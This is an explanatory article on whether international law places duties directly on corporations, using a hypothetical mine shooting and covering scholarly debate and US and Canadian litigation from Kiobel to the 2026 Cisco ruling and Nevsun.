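# Binding corporations directly under international law

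## What it means to bind a company under international law

International law consists of the rules that states make with one another, mainly through treaties and through shared practices that they regard as obligatory. Most of its duties fall on states. Companies ordinarily answer to the national laws and courts of the country where they are based and of the countries where they do business. Since the early 1970s, people have disputed whether international law should also place duties on companies themselves, especially human rights duties, and whether it already does so in a few fields.

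In a hypothetical case, Tarrow Mining has its seat in a rich country and owns all the shares in Tarrow Local, which runs a copper mine in a poorer one. Villagers gather at the mine gate to protest the loss of their farmland, and guards employed by Tarrow Local open fire, wounding eleven of them. The country where Tarrow Mining has its seat is the home state, and the country where the group operates and has invested is the host state.

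On the traditional view, neither company has broken international law, even if it has broken the law of the host state. This is because of how international law is made.

### Treaties, custom and soft law

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty in force since 1980, sets out the rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A state becomes a party by consenting, often through ratification, which means formally confirming that it accepts the text. The treaty then binds that state (Article 26), and the state cannot use its own national law as an excuse for failing to perform (Article 27). A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented (Article 34). So if the host state has ratified a treaty on the protection of protesters and the home state has not, the home state owes the villagers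 nothing under it.

Alston (2024) observes in *Non-State Actors* that in the vast majority of cases only states can become parties to human rights treaties, which leaves businesses at the margins of the system. But a treaty can still bind companies that cannot join it, just as criminal law binds people who never signed it. John Ruggie, a political scientist whom the UN Secretary-General appointed as Special Representative on business and human rights, took this view. He wrote in *Business and human rights* (2007) that nothing prevents states from imposing international responsibilities directly on companies, and that the question is whether they have done so.

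Custom, the other main source, is unwritten. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), it requires both a general practice and acceptance of that practice as law, so a practice that states follow only out of habit does not qualify. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. A customary rule binds even states that never signed a treaty containing it, except a state that objected while the rule was forming and has kept objecting. A treaty rule can also become custom and so bind states outside the treaty.

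The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, also concluded that only the conduct of states and international organisations can count as practice that makes custom. If Tarrow and all its competitors adopted a strict code for mine guards and kept to it for thirty years, no customary rule would follow from that alone. States would have to act in the belief that the law required them to. Ruggie's preliminary research in 2007 found no uniform and consistent state practice that established corporate responsibilities under custom.

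Soft law ranks below both sources and consists of agreed international standards that are not legally binding. States may choose it because they are not ready for anything firmer, or because they think a binding rule would not suit the problem. Ruggie adds that states sometimes adopt soft law to keep a binding measure from gaining momentum.

### Direct and indirect obligations

A direct obligation is a duty that international law itself places on a company, whether or not any national law repeats it. An indirect obligation reaches the company only through a national law that a treaty requires states to pass. Nearly all obligations in force are indirect. In *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*, Vázquez (2005) found that only a small number of norms apply directly to non-state actors, primarily those on war crimes, crimes against humanity and forced labour.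 Ruggie reviewed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the core UN human rights treaties and the core labour conventions, and concluded that none seemed to impose direct legal responsibilities on companies.

Much of the argument about direct obligations is hard to follow because people run four questions together:

- Whom does the rule address: the state, or the company?
- Which legal order creates the company's duty: international law, or the law of some country?
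- Which body can judge whether the company has broken it?
- What sanction follows if it has?

International law can impose a duty directly even when only national courts can enforce it. Piracy and slavery are the classic examples. International law made individuals directly responsible for both long before any international court could try them, and Ruggie notes that only national legal systems could hold the offenders liable.

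Not everyone separates obligation from enforcement. López Latorre (2020), in *In Defence of Direct Obligations for Businesses Under International Human Rights Law*, reads Vázquez as counting an obligation as direct only if an international mechanism enforces it. López Latorre separates the two, and so can hold that companies already have direct obligations under existing law while conceding that those obligations depend wholly on states to implement and enforce them. Campaigners tend towards the narrower usage. For Stop Corporate Impunity, in *Arguments for Establishing Proper and Direct Obligations* (2022), establishing direct obligations means that companies "can be held directly responsible" under a UN treaty. Part of the disagreement over whether direct obligations exist today is therefore about what "direct" means. The wider definition fits the history of piracy better, but a duty can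 meet it and still be of no practical use to anyone.

### One shooting under three treaties

Suppose first that the host state has ratified only a treaty that binds states, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Covenant obliges each party to protect people against private persons and companies as well as against its own officials. The guards work for a private firm, so their shots are not ordinarily the act of the host state, though they might be if the firm performed public functions or the state controlled it. The host state can still breach the Covenant by failing to regulate armed guards, or by failing to investigate the shooting, punish the culprits or provide redress. At the international level, the villagers' grievance is against the host state. Against Tarrow Local they have only the remedies that national law provides, perhaps a prosecution for assault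 or a claim for damages, and if national law provides none, the Covenant does not supply one. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that oversees the Covenant, confirmed this reading in a passage that Ruggie quotes. It denied that the treaty's obligations have "direct horizontal effect as a matter of international law", meaning that they operate between private parties only under domestic law.

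A treaty could require states to make companies liable for violence by their guards, as an existing treaty does for bribery. Article 2 of the Anti-Bribery Convention, negotiated at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), requires each party to establish the liability of legal persons for bribing foreign officials. (A legal person is an entity other than a human being, such as a company, that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties.) Each party does so "in accordance with its legal principles", which leaves states considerable discretion. The Council of Europe's *Liability of the Legal Person (Entity)*, a guide for anti-corruption investigators, explains that the sanctions international standards call for may be criminal, civil or administrative.

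In the mine example, a treaty of this type would lead the host state to pass a statute under which a prosecutor could charge Tarrow Local in a local court. The home state, if it had also joined the treaty, might pass a statute that reached Tarrow Mining. One company could then receive a criminal conviction and the other an administrative fine for the same events. The villagers are better off than under the Covenant alone, because the treaty spells out what the state must do about companies. Even so, the company's duty comes only from the statute. If the host state's parliament never passes one, the state has breached the treaty but Tarrow Local has not.

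A treaty could instead bind the company directly and give a court power over it. One article might prohibit companies from using unlawful force against people living near their operations, and another might allow an international court to hear victims' claims and order compensation. Under such a treaty, Tarrow Local would have broken international law on the day of the shooting, even if the host state's statutes allowed guards to fire on trespassers. The villagers could sue the company for compensation in the international court without waiting for any parliament to pass a law.

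States still have to write and ratify the treaty. The treaty has to specify whether it covers the parent company or only the subsidiary, and whether its reach depends on where the injury happened or where the company has its seat. Any money awarded also has to be collected, and a judgment may be worth little if Tarrow's assets are in its home state and that state has not joined the treaty.

Vázquez used this dependence on states to argue against direct obligations generally. If effective enforcement backs the duties, states lose control over compliance and will strongly resist. Without such enforcement, companies will probably disregard the duties widely, which does little for victims and harms international law. A middle option is a treaty that places the duty on the company but leaves national courts to judge compliance. States would give up less control and might object less. In the mining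 case, though, the villagers would need a national court that was willing and able to hear them.

### Duty, responsibility and liability

A duty (or obligation) is a legal requirement, and a company that breaches it acts unlawfully. Tarrow Local's duty might be to keep its guards from shooting at unarmed people.

"Responsibility" has a less settled meaning. In his 2007 report, Ruggie used it for legal, social and moral obligations, and used "accountability" for the mechanisms that hold companies to them. In later UN usage, the corporate responsibility to respect human rights is an expectation that applies to every company but is not in itself a legal duty. The word has this sense in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Backer (2024) quotes their disclaimer that nothing in them "should be read as creating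 new international law obligations". International lawyers also use the term "state responsibility" for the legal consequences of a state's wrongful act.

Liability is exposure to a legal consequence such as a fine or an order to pay compensation. It usually, but not always, follows from a breach of duty. The international convention on oil pollution damage provides that a ship's owner, who may be a company, "shall be liable" for damage from escaped oil. The clause bases liability on the escape and the damage, and does not mention carelessness. Deva (2014), in *The Human Rights Obligations of Business*, a paper in favour of a binding international instrument, cites it as proof that international law can apply directly to companies.

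### Why national law left a gap

Few people would ask for more if the courts of the host state or the home state could reliably deal with the Tarrow companies. The first obstacle is the doctrine of separate corporate personality, which treats each company in a group as a distinct legal person, even when one owns all the shares in another. Tarrow Local employed the guards, so it owes the damages, but it may own little beyond a pit and some trucks. Tarrow Mining has the profits but can reply that it did not shoot anyone. Courts sometimes set the separation aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but Ruggie found no uniform formula for when they do. According to Deva, companies use separate personality to delay or deny liability.

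The host state is the obvious place to sue, but its courts may be weak, or its government may put its need for the mine's revenue ahead of a trial. Ruggie reported that many of the most serious corporate abuses take place in what the OECD calls weak governance zones, where the state cannot or will not meet its responsibilities.

That leaves the home state, which is usually allowed to act but seldom required to. As of 2007, according to Ruggie's reading of the UN committees that oversee the human rights treaties, those treaties neither required states to exercise jurisdiction over business abuse abroad nor prohibited it. International law permits a state to do so on recognised grounds, such as the wrongdoer being its national, provided that the exercise of jurisdiction is reasonable overall. A judge may still decline the case under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens* because a court elsewhere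 is better placed to hear it. For the villagers, that court would be in the host state, which they were trying to avoid.

Deva points out that for most of the twentieth century some 90 per cent of multinationals were based in the United States, Europe or Japan, and that some states opposed an international instrument because they thought it would harm those businesses. When Ruggie surveyed governments about their policies, very few reported any designed specifically for corporate human rights problems, and very few explicitly considered human rights when granting export credit or negotiating investment treaties. Too few governments replied for him to draw robust conclusions, but the answers are consistent with Deva's account.

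Ruggie also noted evidence that firms operating in a single country, and state-owned companies, are often worse offenders than the well-known multinationals. A rule aimed only at multinational groups like Tarrow would not cover a mine that the host state ran itself.

### The kinds of instrument

A consultation for a United Nations (2005) report identified over 200 initiatives and standards relevant to corporate social responsibility. The main kinds of international instrument differ in their effect on companies.

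| Kind of instrument | Effect on a company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights treaty | None directly; states must protect people from corporate abuse | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights |
| Treaty requiring corporate liability | A duty under the national law that states must pass | OECD Anti-Bribery Convention |
| Civil liability convention | Liability for specified damage, in terms fixed by the treaty | Oil pollution convention |
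| International criminal statute | Its officers may face trial as individuals | Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court |
| Investment treaty | Rights, which it can enforce against the host state in arbitration | Bilateral investment treaties |
| Soft law | Expectations without legal force | UN Guiding Principles; OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises |

States have also tried to write general rules for companies in a single text at the UN. The last draft of a Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations dates from 1990, and it failed because developed and developing countries could not agree. Draft Norms followed in 2003, but the UN Commission on Human Rights did not approve them. Ecuador called for a legally binding framework in 2013, and since 2014 states have been negotiating a treaty on business and human rights at the Human Rights Council.

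## Whether a company can hold duties under international law

Someone who says that Tarrow Local wronged the villagers under international law may mean that companies can have international duties, that they already have a duty not to shoot protesters, or that states ought to create one. Writers often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it settled the others. The first is the easiest to establish, but it doesn't help the villagers on its own.

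### Capacity

An entity that can hold rights or duties under international law has "international legal personality" and is called a "subject" of international law. On the older view, only states qualified. The usual authority for a wider view is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). It is an advisory opinion, a non-binding answer to a legal question from another UN body. After a UN mediator was killed in Jerusalem, the General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim reparation from a state responsible for harm to its agents.

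The judges first defined the capacity to bring an international claim as access to the customary methods of pressing one, such as protest, negotiation and submission to a tribunal. States have that access, and the UN would have it too if it had rights that its members had to respect. The Charter, its founding treaty, did not settle whether it had such rights, so the judges looked at what the members had done. They had given the organisation organs and tasks, promised to assist it, granted it legal capacity and immunities in their territories, and concluded agreements with it. The judges thought all this made sense only if the UN had international personality. They concluded that it was "a subject of international law and capable of possessing international rights and duties".

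Advocates of corporate duties rely on two remarks in the International Court of Justice's opinion. The Court observed that the subjects of a legal system need not be identical in nature or in the extent of their rights, and that their nature depends on the needs of the community. It also stressed that the UN was not a state. A state has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, whereas the UN has those that follow from its purposes and functions. An entity can therefore have some legal personality without having all the rights and duties of a state, and other kinds of entity can become subjects of international law.

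The rest of the reasoning applies poorly to companies. The UN had personality because states created it by treaty and meant it to do things that it could not do without personality. Tarrow Mining exists because somebody registered it under the company law of its home state. No group of states entrusted it with a task, and it can mine copper without any standing in international law. The opinion supports only the view that states can make a company a subject of international law.

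Individual people are a closer precedent, because they already bear duties under international law. Vázquez points to the criminal tribunals that the UN Security Council set up in the 1990s. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, created in May 1993, could try crimes committed since January 1991, and the one for Rwanda, created in November 1994, could try crimes committed since January 1994. Criminal courts must not punish people under rules that did not bind them when they acted, so the rules these tribunals applied must have bound individuals before either tribunal existed.

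Vázquez thinks extending duties under international law from individuals to companies is a small step. A company acts through people and is owned by them, and holding it responsible for what its managers do is a plain application of agency, the doctrine that a principal is responsible for an agent. A company even resembles a state more than a human being does, since companies and states are both artificial persons made up of groups.

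Companies also hold rights, such as those that investors enforce against host states in arbitration. Andrew Clapham built on this in his 2006 book *Human Rights Obligations of Non-State Actors*, which Alvarez (2011), in *Are Corporations “Subjects” of International Law?*, quotes at length. Clapham's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies hold some rights under international law.
2. Whatever holds such a right has some international personality.
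3. Whatever has some international personality can also bear duties.
4. So companies can bear duties under international law.

His example is *The Sunday Times*, a British newspaper that has rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. If the newspaper has enough legal personality to hold those rights, he wrote, it "might surely have enough personality and capacity" to hold duties.

Investment treaties support premise 1 less firmly than they seem to. Under an older practice called espousal, a state pursued its national's grievance as the state's own claim. If investment arbitration is only a streamlined form of espousal, the investor is enforcing a right that belongs to its home state, a difficulty that the newspaper's rights do not raise. Alvarez reports that some scholars and arbitrators have begun to treat investment treaty rights as the investor's own, but the matter was unsettled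 when he wrote.

Premise 3 is only a reasonable presumption. Legal systems often give rights to those who cannot bear the matching duties. For example, a newborn can inherit a house but cannot be convicted of a crime until years later. The 1949 opinion itself allows for subjects with different sets of rights and duties.

The rights that investors hold under international law do not show that companies have duties now. States granted those rights in particular clauses of particular treaties. A clause that promises Tarrow Mining fair treatment by the host state does not govern how the company's guards must behave. However, the tribunal in *Urbaser*, a dispute between an investor and Argentina, was prepared to consider that an investor might owe human rights duties.

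A simpler argument for capacity, which does not rely on legal personality, is that states can address a rule to a company if they choose. Ratner (2001), in *Corporations and Human Rights*, reasons that if states can accept corporate rights and duties in some areas, "there is no theoretical bar to recognizing duties more broadly". *Corporate Obligations under International Law* (2004), a paper for a conference of the International Law Association, likewise finds "no reasons of principle" against direct obligations. Vázquez, who opposes most such obligations, agrees with Ratner that there is no conceptual obstacle.

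Some lawyers still resist the idea that a company can hold duties under international law. Ian Brownlie, who wrote a standard textbook, accepted international organisations as subjects of international law because states had given them certain capacities. He would not accept companies, although states have also given them the capacity to bring international claims. Alvarez is one of several who find this incoherent. Christopher Greenwood, an expert witness in an American lawsuit against an oil company, wrote that human rights law "still imposes obligations only upon States". His statement describes the present law and is compatible with states changing it.

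### Alvarez's case against the personality debate

Alvarez calls the question of whether companies are subjects of international law "at best a distraction". He considers the reasoning circular. In 1949, the International Court of Justice found that the UN was a legal person because it acted like one. Similarly, Clapham finds that companies are legal persons because international law already treats them as such, and can then infer further rights and duties from that finding.

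He also thinks the label is dangerous because people take it literally. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), a five-to-four majority of the US Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate spending on election speech, reasoning that companies are associations of persons like any other. Something similar happened to international organisations. The judges of 1949 were careful to say that the UN was not a state, but the International Law Commission later took its draft rules on the responsibility of international organisations almost entirely from its rules for states.

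Alvarez argues that human rights advocates want companies to be persons for the purpose of duties but not of rights. They may not be able to separate the two. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that states must act to prevent private parties from violating people's rights. If Tarrow Mining is a person in the same sense as a villager, its lawyers could argue to an arbitrator that the host state had a duty to protect the mine from the crowd at the gate. Arbitrators might also become less willing to let states amend or leave investment treaties, on the ground that companies had acquired their own rights under them.

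These are warnings about what might happen. Alvarez concedes that arbitrators had said little on most of these questions and that the same results could come about without any reference to legal personality. Refusing the label also has a drawback. Vázquez observes that the law limits shareholders' liability on the condition that the company is treated as a separate person. Denying that it is a person once liability is in issue would let shareholders keep the benefit without meeting the condition.

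Alvarez accepts that companies now have both rights and responsibilities under international law, and objects only to deducing them from personhood. He thinks lawyers should ask of each rule whether it applies to companies. He reads Clapham as reaching much the same conclusion. Rosalyn Higgins, a British international lawyer, had already proposed dropping the term "subjects" and speaking only of "participants" in the international legal process.

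### Duties that companies may already have

One argument for existing duties starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose preamble addresses "every individual and every organ of society". Louis Henkin, an American authority on human rights, wrote that this phrase "excludes no one, no company, no market". Vázquez replies that, under the preamble, individuals and organs are to promote respect for rights through teaching, education, and progressive national and international measures. That wording fits the view that companies have legal duties only once states have taken such measures. The Declaration was also not binding, and even supporters of corporate duties admit that this part of its preamble has not become customary law.

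Others argue from the nature of human rights. If everyone has a right to life, it seems strange that a policeman can violate it by shooting someone but a company guard cannot. Carrillo-Santarelli (2015), in *The Necessity and Possibility of a Binding Approach to International Corporate Human Rights Responsibilities*, bases the case on dignity, equality and universality, and holds that every victim of a non-state violation is entitled to full protection. López Latorre also appeals to human dignity, which he applies to "any social actor".

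This is a good moral argument, but it does not identify a legal rule. Vázquez's counterexample is the American Bill of Rights. Its framers believed in natural rights, yet it binds governments almost exclusively. A society can accept that a right belongs to everyone and still decide that placing duties on the state is the best way to protect it.

A state can have a duty to protect people from companies even if the companies themselves owe those people nothing under international law. The international convention against racial discrimination, for example, requires each party to end discrimination by "any persons, group, or organization". That wording plainly covers companies, but only a state can breach the convention.

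Ratner relies on a trend in state practice, citing the prosecutions of industrialists after the Second World War and treaties on labour, the environment and corruption. As Vázquez reads him, however, most of these examples involve indirect obligations, and Ratner himself distinguishes them from European Union law, which places obligations on businesses directly. The EU is a real example, but it is hard to generalise from because some observers regard it as closer to a constitutional government than to an international regime.

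Whoever asserts a rule of customary international law has to produce the state practice behind it. Clapham would reverse that burden. He argues that, with so many non-state actors now active internationally, those who say that only states bear human rights obligations should have to explain why. Ruggie's preliminary research did not find state practice to support a customary rule binding companies, and neither Clapham's reasoning about capacity nor Henkin's reading of a preamble provides any.

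The argument is much stronger for the few norms, such as those on war crimes and forced labour, that already bind private persons directly. For these norms, lawyers dispute whether a company itself can be liable or only the people who act for it. Greenwood and James Crawford, another expert witness in the same lawsuit, said that outside American decisions companies had generally not been found liable under international law. Vázquez suspects that such experts deny only that the company, as distinct from its staff, is liable for a breach, not that the prohibitions apply.

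Alvarez thinks the gap might be filled from general principles of law, another source of international law, which draws on rules common to national legal systems. If most countries punish companies for comparable acts, that is some evidence of an international principle. Judges have disagreed with one another, as *Kiobel* in the United States and *Nevsun* in Canada show. None of this would help the people shot at Tarrow's gate, because a crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and one burst of gunfire at one mine would hardly qualify.

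### Whether states should create such duties

The usual argument for new duties is that some companies have outgrown the states meant to regulate them. Advocates often say that the fifteen largest companies have more revenue than all but thirteen states. Jagdish Bhagwati, an economist, objects that this compares companies' total sales with countries' value added, and that on a like-for-like basis only two of the fifty largest economies are companies. Vázquez thinks this dispute matters little, because some multinationals can put real pressure on some governments, and poor countries may relax their rules to attract investment. It also matters little whether multinationals do more good than harm overall, since states presumably do more good than harm too, and international law still imposes human rights duties on them.

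A common objection is that direct duties for corporations would let states escape their own. In litigation over Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam, the law professor Kenneth Anderson argued that corporate obligations fragment responsibility, dilute accountability and let states "morally off the hook". Vázquez replies that if this were so, states would welcome corporate duties, yet they hesitated over the Norms, the 2003 draft UN text that set out such duties. But Vázquez himself attributes the shelving of the Norms largely to corporate lobbying, so it provides little evidence of whether governments expected a lighter burden.

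A better reply is that duties can overlap, and one party's breach does not excuse another's. According to *Corporate Obligations under International Law*, the drafters of the Norms meant corporate duties to "supplement and not replace" those of states. States can write this expressly into a treaty. If Tarrow Local breached a duty by shooting, the host state would still be in breach for leaving armed guards unregulated. There remains a political risk that ministers will blame the company whatever the treaty's terms, but they can already do that now.

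The objection that rights written for governments do not fit companies is harder to answer. No company can grant asylum or nationality, or hold a criminal trial. Social and economic rights pose more of a problem, because companies can affect them. The covenant on those rights requires each state to realise them progressively, "to the maximum of its available resources". Vázquez wonders what this could mean for an employer, which might have to pay the highest wages it can afford or provide health care to the surrounding district. Someone would then have to decide which resources were "available" and so distinguish adequate profits from excessive ones. He thinks bodies representing a whole society should make such judgments.

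Ratner would leave out the functions that only governments perform and extend other duties to companies within the sphere of their activities. That deals with asylum and trials but not with wages, since paying people is clearly within a company's activities. Alvarez does better here by working from the bottom up, starting with what companies are and do and then asking which duties suit them. A ban on shooting unarmed people could apply to Tarrow Local almost unchanged, but a duty to realise the right to health would need rewriting from the beginning, and a treaty could reasonably leave it with the state.

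Another worry is that those who bear duties will claim a say in making the law. A company under a treaty duty could complain that, unlike a state, it never consented. The complaint has little force in principle. People accused of war crimes did not negotiate the Geneva Conventions, and in national law citizens must obey statutes that their own representatives voted against. Companies also already influence international law without bearing many duties under it, and withholding duties would not end that influence. Alvarez lists their seats on government delegations, their part in setting telecommunications standards and the investment claims through which they help to shape the law. In 1983, Jonathan Charney thought that companies should be allowed to take part in making international law but that giving them complete legal personality would be unwise.

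The lack of consent matters more for compliance. Vázquez predicts that companies would disregard unenforced duties because they differ from states. States mostly keep their treaties without any police force because they chose the rules, fear retaliation, value their reputation among fewer than two hundred other states and depend on the legal system as a whole. A company in a competitive market has weaker reasons of this kind to obey a rule that costs it money. Vázquez calls his account sketchy and offers no data on how companies behave under unenforced international rules. He also admits that the prospect of a future tribunal might be enough to make companies comply, although he doubts that states would create one.

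Vázquez thinks states would hesitate to create duties that an international court could enforce against companies, because governments would lose control over compliance. As long as only the state answers for a breach, it can decide when its nationals will comply and shield them when they do not. Violations can also be useful, since customary law sometimes changes when enough states break an old rule and a new one forms. Vázquez compares the move to direct duties with the change that the US Constitution made. Under the Articles of Confederation, the central government could give orders only to the states, which often ignored them. The Constitution let it legislate for individuals, and the founders saw this as the difference between a treaty and a nation.

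Vázquez makes his comparison with a broad set of duties in mind, and states would give up much less by accepting a short list. He concedes that the freedom to break a rule has little value when nobody intends to reconsider the rule, as with the ban on war crimes. He suggests that states might accept a few obligations for companies, such as a duty not to torture, if they were convinced that nothing could justify a breach. Even that duty would be new law, because the present ban on torture is generally understood to bind only state actors directly.

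## Lawsuits that tested whether companies can breach international law

The Alien Tort Statute, an American law, is the main reason judges have had to decide whether companies already have duties under international law. Congress passed it in 1789, and it lets federal courts hear a foreigner's suit for a tort (a civil wrong such as assault) that violates the law of nations or a US treaty. Lawyers hardly used it until 1980, when a federal appeals court allowed foreign plaintiffs to sue a foreign torturer under it.

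The "law of nations" here means customary international law. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2010), the majority at the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, wrote that plaintiffs at first sued only notorious individuals and that the earliest suit against a company, the oil producer Unocal, seemed to date from 1997. Many defendants settled because juries could award enormous sums, such as the $4.5 billion verdict against Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader. Few cases reached an appeal, and for years the Second Circuit heard suits against companies without considering whether the statute applied to them.

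The Supreme Court set the governing test in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). It held that the 1789 statute gives courts the power to hear cases but does not itself give anyone a right to sue (a cause of action). Judges could still create a cause of action if doing so was prudent and the norm was about as definite and as widely accepted as the offences that lawyers of 1789 had in mind (piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct). In a footnote, the Court also told judges to consider whether international law extends liability to the kind of defendant before them.

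### Kiobel and Flomo

Esther Kiobel and others from Nigeria's Ogoni region sued the parent companies of the Shell group. They alleged that the companies, through a Nigerian subsidiary, had helped the government crush protests against oil extraction in 1993 and 1994. Soldiers had killed, beaten and raped villagers, and the companies had allegedly transported, fed and paid the soldiers and let them launch attacks from company property.

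Two of the three judges dismissed the case on a ground that protected every company. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Without a relevant treaty, the statute covers only violations of custom.
2. Custom itself must settle who is liable, as well as what conduct it forbids.
3. A customary norm must be specific, universal and obligatory, and whoever relies on it must prove it.
4. No international tribunal has ever held a company liable under the customary law of human rights.
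5. So custom contains no norm of corporate liability, and the statute does not reach companies.

For step 4, the majority relied heavily on the Nuremberg judgments. They added that, because of step 3, the plaintiffs would lose even if the international sources were merely silent about companies. Victims could still sue a company's managers under the statute, or the company itself under national law.

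In his separate opinion in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum*, Leval (2010), the third judge on the panel, agreed that this complaint should fail because it did not show that the companies intended the abuses. But he rejected step 2. On his account, custom forbids a short list of heinous acts and leaves enforcement almost entirely to each state. Most states do not award damages for such acts, but the United States chose to do so. Step 4 then loses its force. International criminal courts try only human beings because many states think that punishment requires a guilty mind, which a company cannot have. That reason does not apply to compensation, which companies pay all over the world.

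Leval's best point is that step 2 would also rule out suits against people, since no general practice makes human violators pay damages either. Yet the majority accepted that victims could sue the managers. The majority answered that custom does make human beings liable for international crimes, and that the statute attaches damages to this liability. This makes their position consistent, but it also makes compensation depend on whom criminal courts can try, which is hard to justify when punishment and compensation serve different purposes. Judge Robert Katzmann of the Second Circuit, whose earlier reasoning the majority had claimed as support, later wrote that he fully agreed with Leval.

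Ten months after *Kiobel*, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, also rejected the majority's reasoning. Twenty-three Liberian children had sued Firestone over hazardous child labour on a 118,000-acre rubber plantation it ran through a subsidiary. Posner (2011), in *Boimah Flomo, et al. v. Firestone Natural Rubber Co., LLC*, called the factual premise of *Kiobel* wrong because the Allies had dissolved German companies under international law after the Second World War. He thought that even if nobody had ever punished a company, some case has to be the first. Like Leval, he distinguished the substance of an international rule from the means of enforcing it, which each country chooses for itself.

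The children still lost. According to Justia's summary of *Flomo v. Firestone Natural Rubber Co., LLC* (2011), the company did not employ the children, who worked to help their parents meet quotas. They also had not given the court an adequate basis for inferring a violation of customary international law.

The two sides disagree about step 2. If customary international law must itself make corporations liable, the *Kiobel* majority wins the argument, since Leval conceded that international law, "of its own force, imposes no liabilities on corporations". But if custom only has to prohibit the conduct, companies can be sued, provided that the prohibition covers them.

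Leval defended this proviso by appealing to the purpose of the law, since a ban on slave trading would achieve little if a trader could keep the profits by incorporating. His argument is convincing for slavery, piracy and genocide, which private persons can already commit under international law, but less so for torture, where the ban generally reaches only state actors. Where the argument holds, international law binds the company directly and American law provides only the remedy.

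### Three rulings that avoided the question

The Supreme Court took *Kiobel* to resolve the disagreement between the appeals courts, but decided it in 2013 on another ground. American courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the Court applied this presumption to claims under the Alien Tort Statute. The Nigerian plaintiffs lost because the abuses had happened in Nigeria. The villagers at Tarrow's gate would lose for the same reason, whatever international law required of the company.

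In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), victims of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories sued a Jordanian bank that they accused of moving money for the attackers. The US Supreme Court voted five to four not to allow suits against foreign corporations. The majority reasoned that such suits risked diplomatic friction and that Congress should decide whether to allow them. It did not decide whether victims could sue American companies.

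In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), six Malians sued two American companies that bought cocoa in Ivory Coast, saying that traffickers had taken them there as children to work on cocoa farms. The US Supreme Court held that general corporate activity in the United States, such as making decisions at headquarters, does not connect a claim closely enough to the country. In separate opinions, five of the nine justices said that American companies should have no special exemption from such lawsuits. Their view did not decide the case, so it did not bind other courts.

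Suits under the statute were never common. Dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al.* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor cited a study that counted 300 suits by 2022, of which 52 succeeded. Courts dismissed the other 248, more than a third of them because the plaintiffs had not identified an actionable breach of international law. New filings fell sharply after the 2013 ruling.

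### Cisco and the end of most such suits

Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, sold technology to China for the Golden Shield, a state surveillance and censorship system. In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China had banned in 1999, sued the company and two of its executives. They alleged that Cisco had tailored the system to identify believers, whom Chinese officials then detained and tortured. The plaintiffs stressed the work of Cisco's engineers in California to get around the bar on foreign claims. They also cited brochures that advertised Cisco's services as useful for the crackdown.

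According to KSAT's *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026), a 2008 company presentation claimed Cisco's products could identify over 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web. Cisco disputes the allegations, which never went to trial.

A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2014, and an appeals court revived it in 2023. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended it by six votes to three. Writing for the majority, Justice Amy Coney Barrett held that judges may not create new causes of action under the statute. She reasoned that such suits endanger foreign relations, since even a case against an American company usually requires a court to judge what foreign officials did. She also reasoned that the power to create rights to sue belongs to Congress, which had passed a narrower law for torture victims in 1991. Although *Sosa* had left room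 for a few new causes of action, the Supreme Court had never recognised one, and Barrett called the class of suitable cases "a null set". She left in place the assumption that victims can sue over the three offences of 1789.

The claim against the two executives failed by eight votes to one because the 1991 law it was brought under does not cover people who aid and abet torture.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not endorse the *Kiobel* majority's view of customary international law. Barrett's reasoning concerns the division of power between American courts and Congress, and it bars a suit against a human torturer as firmly as one against a corporation. Sotomayor wrote that everyone agreed Cisco would have violated universally recognised norms if the allegations were true, but she inferred that agreement largely from Cisco's silence. Cisco had not contested the content of international law at that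 stage, and it won on other arguments. Its silence is therefore much weaker evidence of a direct obligation than a concession would have been.

In July 2026 CACI, a military contractor, argued before another federal appeals court that the Supreme Court's Cisco ruling bars the claims of Iraqis who were abused at the Abu Ghraib prison (CACI, 2026). In 2024 a jury had ordered the company to pay three of them $42 million. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief supporting the Falun Gong plaintiffs, criticised the ruling in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). AsiaOne's *US Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong* quotes the plaintiffs' lawyer, Paul Hoffman, as saying it was now up to Congress to act.

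### Nevsun in Canada

Canada has no equivalent statute. In *Nevsun Resources Ltd. v. Araya* (2020), three Eritrean refugees argued instead that customary international law is part of Canadian common law, the law that judges develop case by case. They said Eritrea had conscripted them into indefinite national service and forced them to work in brutal conditions at the Bisha mine. Nevsun, a British Columbia company, owned 60 per cent of the mine through subsidiaries. The workers claimed damages for ordinary torts such as battery and, separately, for breaches of the customary bans on slavery, forced labour, cruel treatment and crimes against humanity. Nevsun denied wrongdoing and asked the courts to throw out the customary claims before trial.

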